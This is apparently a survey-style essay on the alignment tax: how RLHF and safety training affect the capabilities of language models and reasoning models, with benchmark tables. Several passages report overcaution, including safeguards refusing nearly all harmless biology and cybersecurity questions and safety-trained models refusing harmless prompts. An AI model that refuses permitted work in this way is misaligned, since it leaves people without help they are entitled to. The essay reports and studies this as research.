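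By these measures, the conflict has probably shrunk for everyday requests. The early RLHF models that recommended therapy at any sign of displeasure would have done badly on over-refusal. But refusal rates can't be compared directly with the 2022 Elo gaps, because an Elo score falls when replies become vaguer or more hedged, while a refusal rate may not change. A refusal rate also doesn't show how helpful the same model would have been without harmlessness training, which the helpful-only models were meant to show.

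Harmlessness still conflicts with helpfulness in some areas. On coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offer a modern version of the 2022 comparison, since they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When a request triggers one of Fable 5's extra safeguards, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that these safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average.

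That average does not show how concentrated the loss of helpfulness was. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (DeepLearning.AI) reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% while keeping those on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch, although the safeguards still block some harmless uses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again one model with two sets of safeguards.

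In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested a simple way of screening requests by measuring how far a request's internal representation in the model lay from those of ordinary helpfulness requests. With the 52B model, a harmful request scored as more unusual than an ordinary one about 85% of the time, and about 94% of the time when the detector was given ten harmful examples. Larger models detected harmful requests better, in line with the preference-model results.

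Scale can also increase the conflict. A more capable model can do more damage when it answers a dangerous request, so its developer has reason to block more borderline ones. Anthropic said it added extra safeguards to Fable 5 because of the model's capabilities, and that it tuned them conservatively to release the model safely and quickly.

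## Does alignment training cost capability, and does the cost disappear in large models?

Alignment training changes the same parameters that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so it could make the model worse at tasks such as exam questions or programming. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax, and a gain an alignment bonus. Bai and colleagues reported severe alignment taxes in their small models. They also considered whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models, and wrote that the answer "seems to be an almost-categorical no".

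### From a prompt to RLHF

Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in 2021 with the prompt of fourteen invented conversations. Askell and colleagues tested models finetuned on Python code, with and without the prompt, on two programming tests, HumanEval and QuixBugs. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, presumably because it confused them, while the 13B and 52B models did noticeably better.

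On Lambada, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, both the prompt and context distillation lowered accuracy slightly, and the drop did not depend much on model size. Changing the layout of the test questions had a much larger effect. Askell and colleagues concluded that prompting reduces the capability of large models very little, but warned that more intensive alignment training might still reduce it. Removing a prompt restores the original model, whereas RLHF may overwrite knowledge the model had learned.

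### The seven benchmarks

Bai and colleagues tested for this on seven benchmarks. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA contain school science questions. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text, TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, and Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The researchers compared HH models with plain language models of the same sizes, so the differences combine the effects of context distillation and RLHF.

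Anthropic ran each benchmark zero-shot, where the model sees only the question, and few-shot, where it first sees several other questions with their answers. These examples show the model what kind of reply is needed.

In zero-shot testing, RLHF lowered the average accuracy of small models and raised that of the 13B and 52B models, though even these large models did not improve on TriviaQA. In few-shot testing, the two large models scored about the same with and without RLHF. Bai and colleagues put the change from loss to gain at about 10B parameters, but they had no model between 2.7B and 13B, so it could occur anywhere in that range. They expect that larger models avoid the loss partly because they forget less of their earlier training when they learn something new.

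The large models' zero-shot advantage probably came from RLHF teaching them to work out what kind of answer is expected, not from greater knowledge. Few-shot examples give a model the same information, which would explain why the advantage disappeared once both models had examples.

RLHF was also a weak substitute for those examples. Bai and colleagues reasoned that a truly helpful model should do as well from an instruction alone as an unaligned model does with examples, but said their models were very far from doing so. Even on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, RLHF closed slightly less than half of the gap.

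### Code and summaries

Bai and colleagues used programming to test whether RLHF damages a skill it doesn't train. They took models finetuned on Python code and gave them the usual RLHF training, whose conversations contained almost no code. They then tested each model on HumanEval, which provides a function's name, inputs and description, and ran the code the model wrote. RLHF lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones. They left out the 2.7B model because its training was unstable, so the size at which RLHF starts to help on this test could be anywhere between 810M and 13B.

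The researchers also measured pass@k, which is how often at least one of *k* attempts passes. This matters because RLHF makes a model's answers more alike. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@10 is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. A second model always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 20% on both measures, which is better than the first model with one attempt but much worse with ten.

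Bai and colleagues tested the 52B models with ten combinations of sampling settings and used each model's best result for each *k* from 1 to 100. The RLHF model was ahead at every *k*, so for code at this size, any loss of variety was too small to cancel the gain from RLHF.

But the gain was modest, and including a couple of coding examples in the prompt improved the original code model slightly more than RLHF did. This again suggests that RLHF mainly helped the model use skills it already had. RLHF gave no advantage when the prompt contained buggy code, although a fully aligned model should still try to write correct code then.

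The summarization test involved only preference models (PMs). Bai and colleagues trained some on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, some on human comparisons of summaries, and some on a mixture. Large PMs trained on the mixture were as accurate on each task as PMs trained only on that task. The researchers did not use these PMs to train an assistant, so they did not test whether an assistant could learn both tasks without getting worse at either.

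### What average accuracy leaves out

RLHF made the models worse at their original task of predicting text. On Stack Overflow answers, the RLHF models were better at telling popular answers from unpopular ones, but had a higher language-modelling loss. That loss can be written as

$$\text{loss} = H(p) + D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

where *p* is the distribution of the text, *q* is the model's prediction, and *H(p)* is the part that no model can remove. Pretraining brings *q* close to *p*, and RLHF then moves *q* towards replies that people prefer. The higher loss matters little to someone chatting with the assistant, but it does matter to someone using the model to estimate how likely a piece of ordinary text is.

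The loss of variety also affected word choice. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as plain models to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word such as "father". On a test of gender bias, they behaved much like context-distilled models sampled at a temperature of about 0.6, a setting that favours the most likely words. Reduced variety doesn't lower scores on a benchmark with one correct answer per question, but someone who asks for ten different story ideas may notice it.

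A benchmark can also understate an RLHF model's ability, because a model with a narrow range of outputs might never phrase an answer the way a rigid test requires. Bai and colleagues expected tests based on free-form replies and human interaction to become more relevant.

The contrast between small and large models has other possible causes. The multiple-choice tests listed the answer options in the question, which helped large models and hurt small ones. Bai and colleagues say this arguably makes the sudden improvement with size misleading. They also caution that part of the small models' loss in capability may come from using feedback collected with 52B models. However, the large models trained for longer with RLHF, so it is more impressive that they lost no capability.

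### Losses in other RLHF models

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reports that RLHF made OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) worse on some public language benchmarks. OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by mixing pretraining updates, which train the model to predict text, into RLHF. Anthropic did not do this. InstructGPT included a model larger than 52B, so size may not fully explain why Anthropic's large models avoided a loss. The two companies also used different training data, and OpenAI added a stage of supervised training.

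The choice of benchmarks also matters. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF reduced performance on translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Anthropic's seven benchmarks did not include translation, and TriviaQA, the only one without a zero-shot gain, tests question answering. A different set of tasks might have shown an average loss in performance.

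Lin and colleagues compared several remedies and found that model merging worked best. It averages the parameters of the models from before and after RLHF, which restores some of the capability lost during RLHF but may undo some of what the model learned from it. According to the survey, a slight loss remains even with the best methods.

### Safety training for reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, and safety training can damage this skill. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made from an ordinary 32B chat model. They finetuned two versions of it, each with five passes through 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. One version's training data had direct refusals with a short, fixed line of reasoning, while the other's came from SafeChain, a dataset with long reasoning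 before each answer.

| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model after direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on direct refusals removed more reasoning ability than the reasoning training had added. The accuracy figures average three tests, and one of them, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems. But the fall from 91.6% to 48.8% on the 500 problems of MATH500 is far too large to be chance.

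These losses occurred in models well above Anthropic's 10B crossover, but they don't directly contradict the 2022 result. Huang and colleagues used supervised training on safety examples alone, while Anthropic's RLHF also rewarded helpful answers to ordinary questions. A model trained only on short refusals for five rounds may stop reasoning at length.

The training data made a large difference in smaller models too. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training on direct refusals cut a 7B model's average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the researchers first rewrote the safety data to resemble the model's own output, accuracy fell only to 48.7%. *Beyond SFT* (2025) also found that the damage to a 7B reasoning model depended on the quality and consistency of the safety data.

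### Does size still help?

In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) applied the same kinds of safety training to six sizes of the Qwen3 reasoning model. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. In their own method, also called ThinkSafe, the model writes its own training data. The researchers tell the model that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. They then record its reasoning and reply, and keep the replies that a separate safety model accepts. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests before safety training, and the change in percentage points after each method.

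| Model size | Accuracy before | Direct refusals | SafeChain | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 45.0% | −4.3 | −5.1 | −1.0 |
| 1.7B | 64.9% | −0.9 | −3.9 | −0.5 |
| 4B | 74.5% | −0.2 | −0.5 | +2.7 |
| 8B | 76.1% | +1.9 | +2.6 | +2.3 |
| 14B | 82.6% | −0.8 | −3.5 | −0.4 |
| 32B | 82.7% | −0.3 | −2.9 | +0.2 |

With direct refusals, the smallest model lost the most capability, as in the 2022 study. With SafeChain, however, the capability loss reappeared at 14B and 32B. The gains at 8B may be partly an artefact, because with direct refusals the whole gain came from GPQA, a science test on which the 8B model had initially scored below the 4B model.

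Averages also hide larger losses on individual tests. Training with SafeChain lowered the 32B model's score by 8.4 points on GPQA and 6.3 on AIME 2024, but a gain of 4.0 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, reduced the average loss to 2.9. Training with direct refusals barely changed the 32B model's accuracy, but the model then refused 39% of harmless prompts in a test of over-refusal.

The training method matters more than size in these results. Training on direct refusals lowered the score of Huang and colleagues' 32B model by 31 points, but lowered that of Lee and colleagues' 32B model by only 0.3. The teams started from different models, and Huang and colleagues retrained all the parameters instead of using LoRA. Across the six Qwen3 sizes, the effect of direct refusals varied by only about six points.

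Lee and colleagues explain the advantage of self-written data with a bound. If the safety filter accepts a share $\alpha$ of the model's own replies to harmless prompts, filtering can change the replies' average accuracy by at most $1-\alpha$, because it removes only that share of them. If the filter accepts 98%, the change is at most two percentage points. The bound applies to the training data, not to errors made during training. It also doesn't cover data from another model, even one of about the same size. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when it trained on safety data written by a 1.5B model from another family.

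Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own replies. When Lee and colleagues used it to make Qwen3-0.6B safer, average reasoning accuracy rose from 45.0% to 45.7%. This shows that even a very small model can be made safer without losing reasoning accuracy, though the experiment doesn't repeat Anthropic's because Qwen3-0.6B had already gone through post-training (all the training after pretraining).

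Canale found more evidence that small models can lose capability during alignment training. He trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B to 72B parameters to give fewer false answers and fewer answers expressing risky goals such as seeking power. A run counted as a success only if the model's MMLU accuracy stayed within two points of where it started. The smallest model succeeded in one of six runs because it lost capability during training. The experiment measured how much training each model needed, not the size of the alignment tax. Canale's review of earlier work still relies on Anthropic's 2021 and 2022 results for evidence of how the tax changes with model size.

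### Can the 2022 comparison still be made?

In 2022, the plain language model was an obvious baseline, because Anthropic's post-training consisted almost entirely of alignment training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) still defines the tax in this way:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after safety training. Post-training now also improves mathematics, programming and long reasoning, and these gains can hide a loss from safety training.

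Whether Huang and colleagues' results count as an alignment tax or a bonus depends on the baseline. After SafeChain training, their model scored 7 points below the reasoning model it came from, but almost 16 points above the chat model from before reasoning training.

The pretrained baseline is also becoming less clear. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. A model made this way has had some alignment training before post-training begins, so comparing it with its final version would miss part of the capability lost to alignment training.

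Developers can still measure the alignment tax by running the same post-training with and without its alignment stages and testing several skills separately. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety, people's preferences and usefulness together, and does not treat a loss of usefulness as unavoidable. This comparison is expensive for the largest models. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes safety training on a 671B reasoning model, the largest used in such an experiment as far as the researchers know, but they mainly tested safety at that size.
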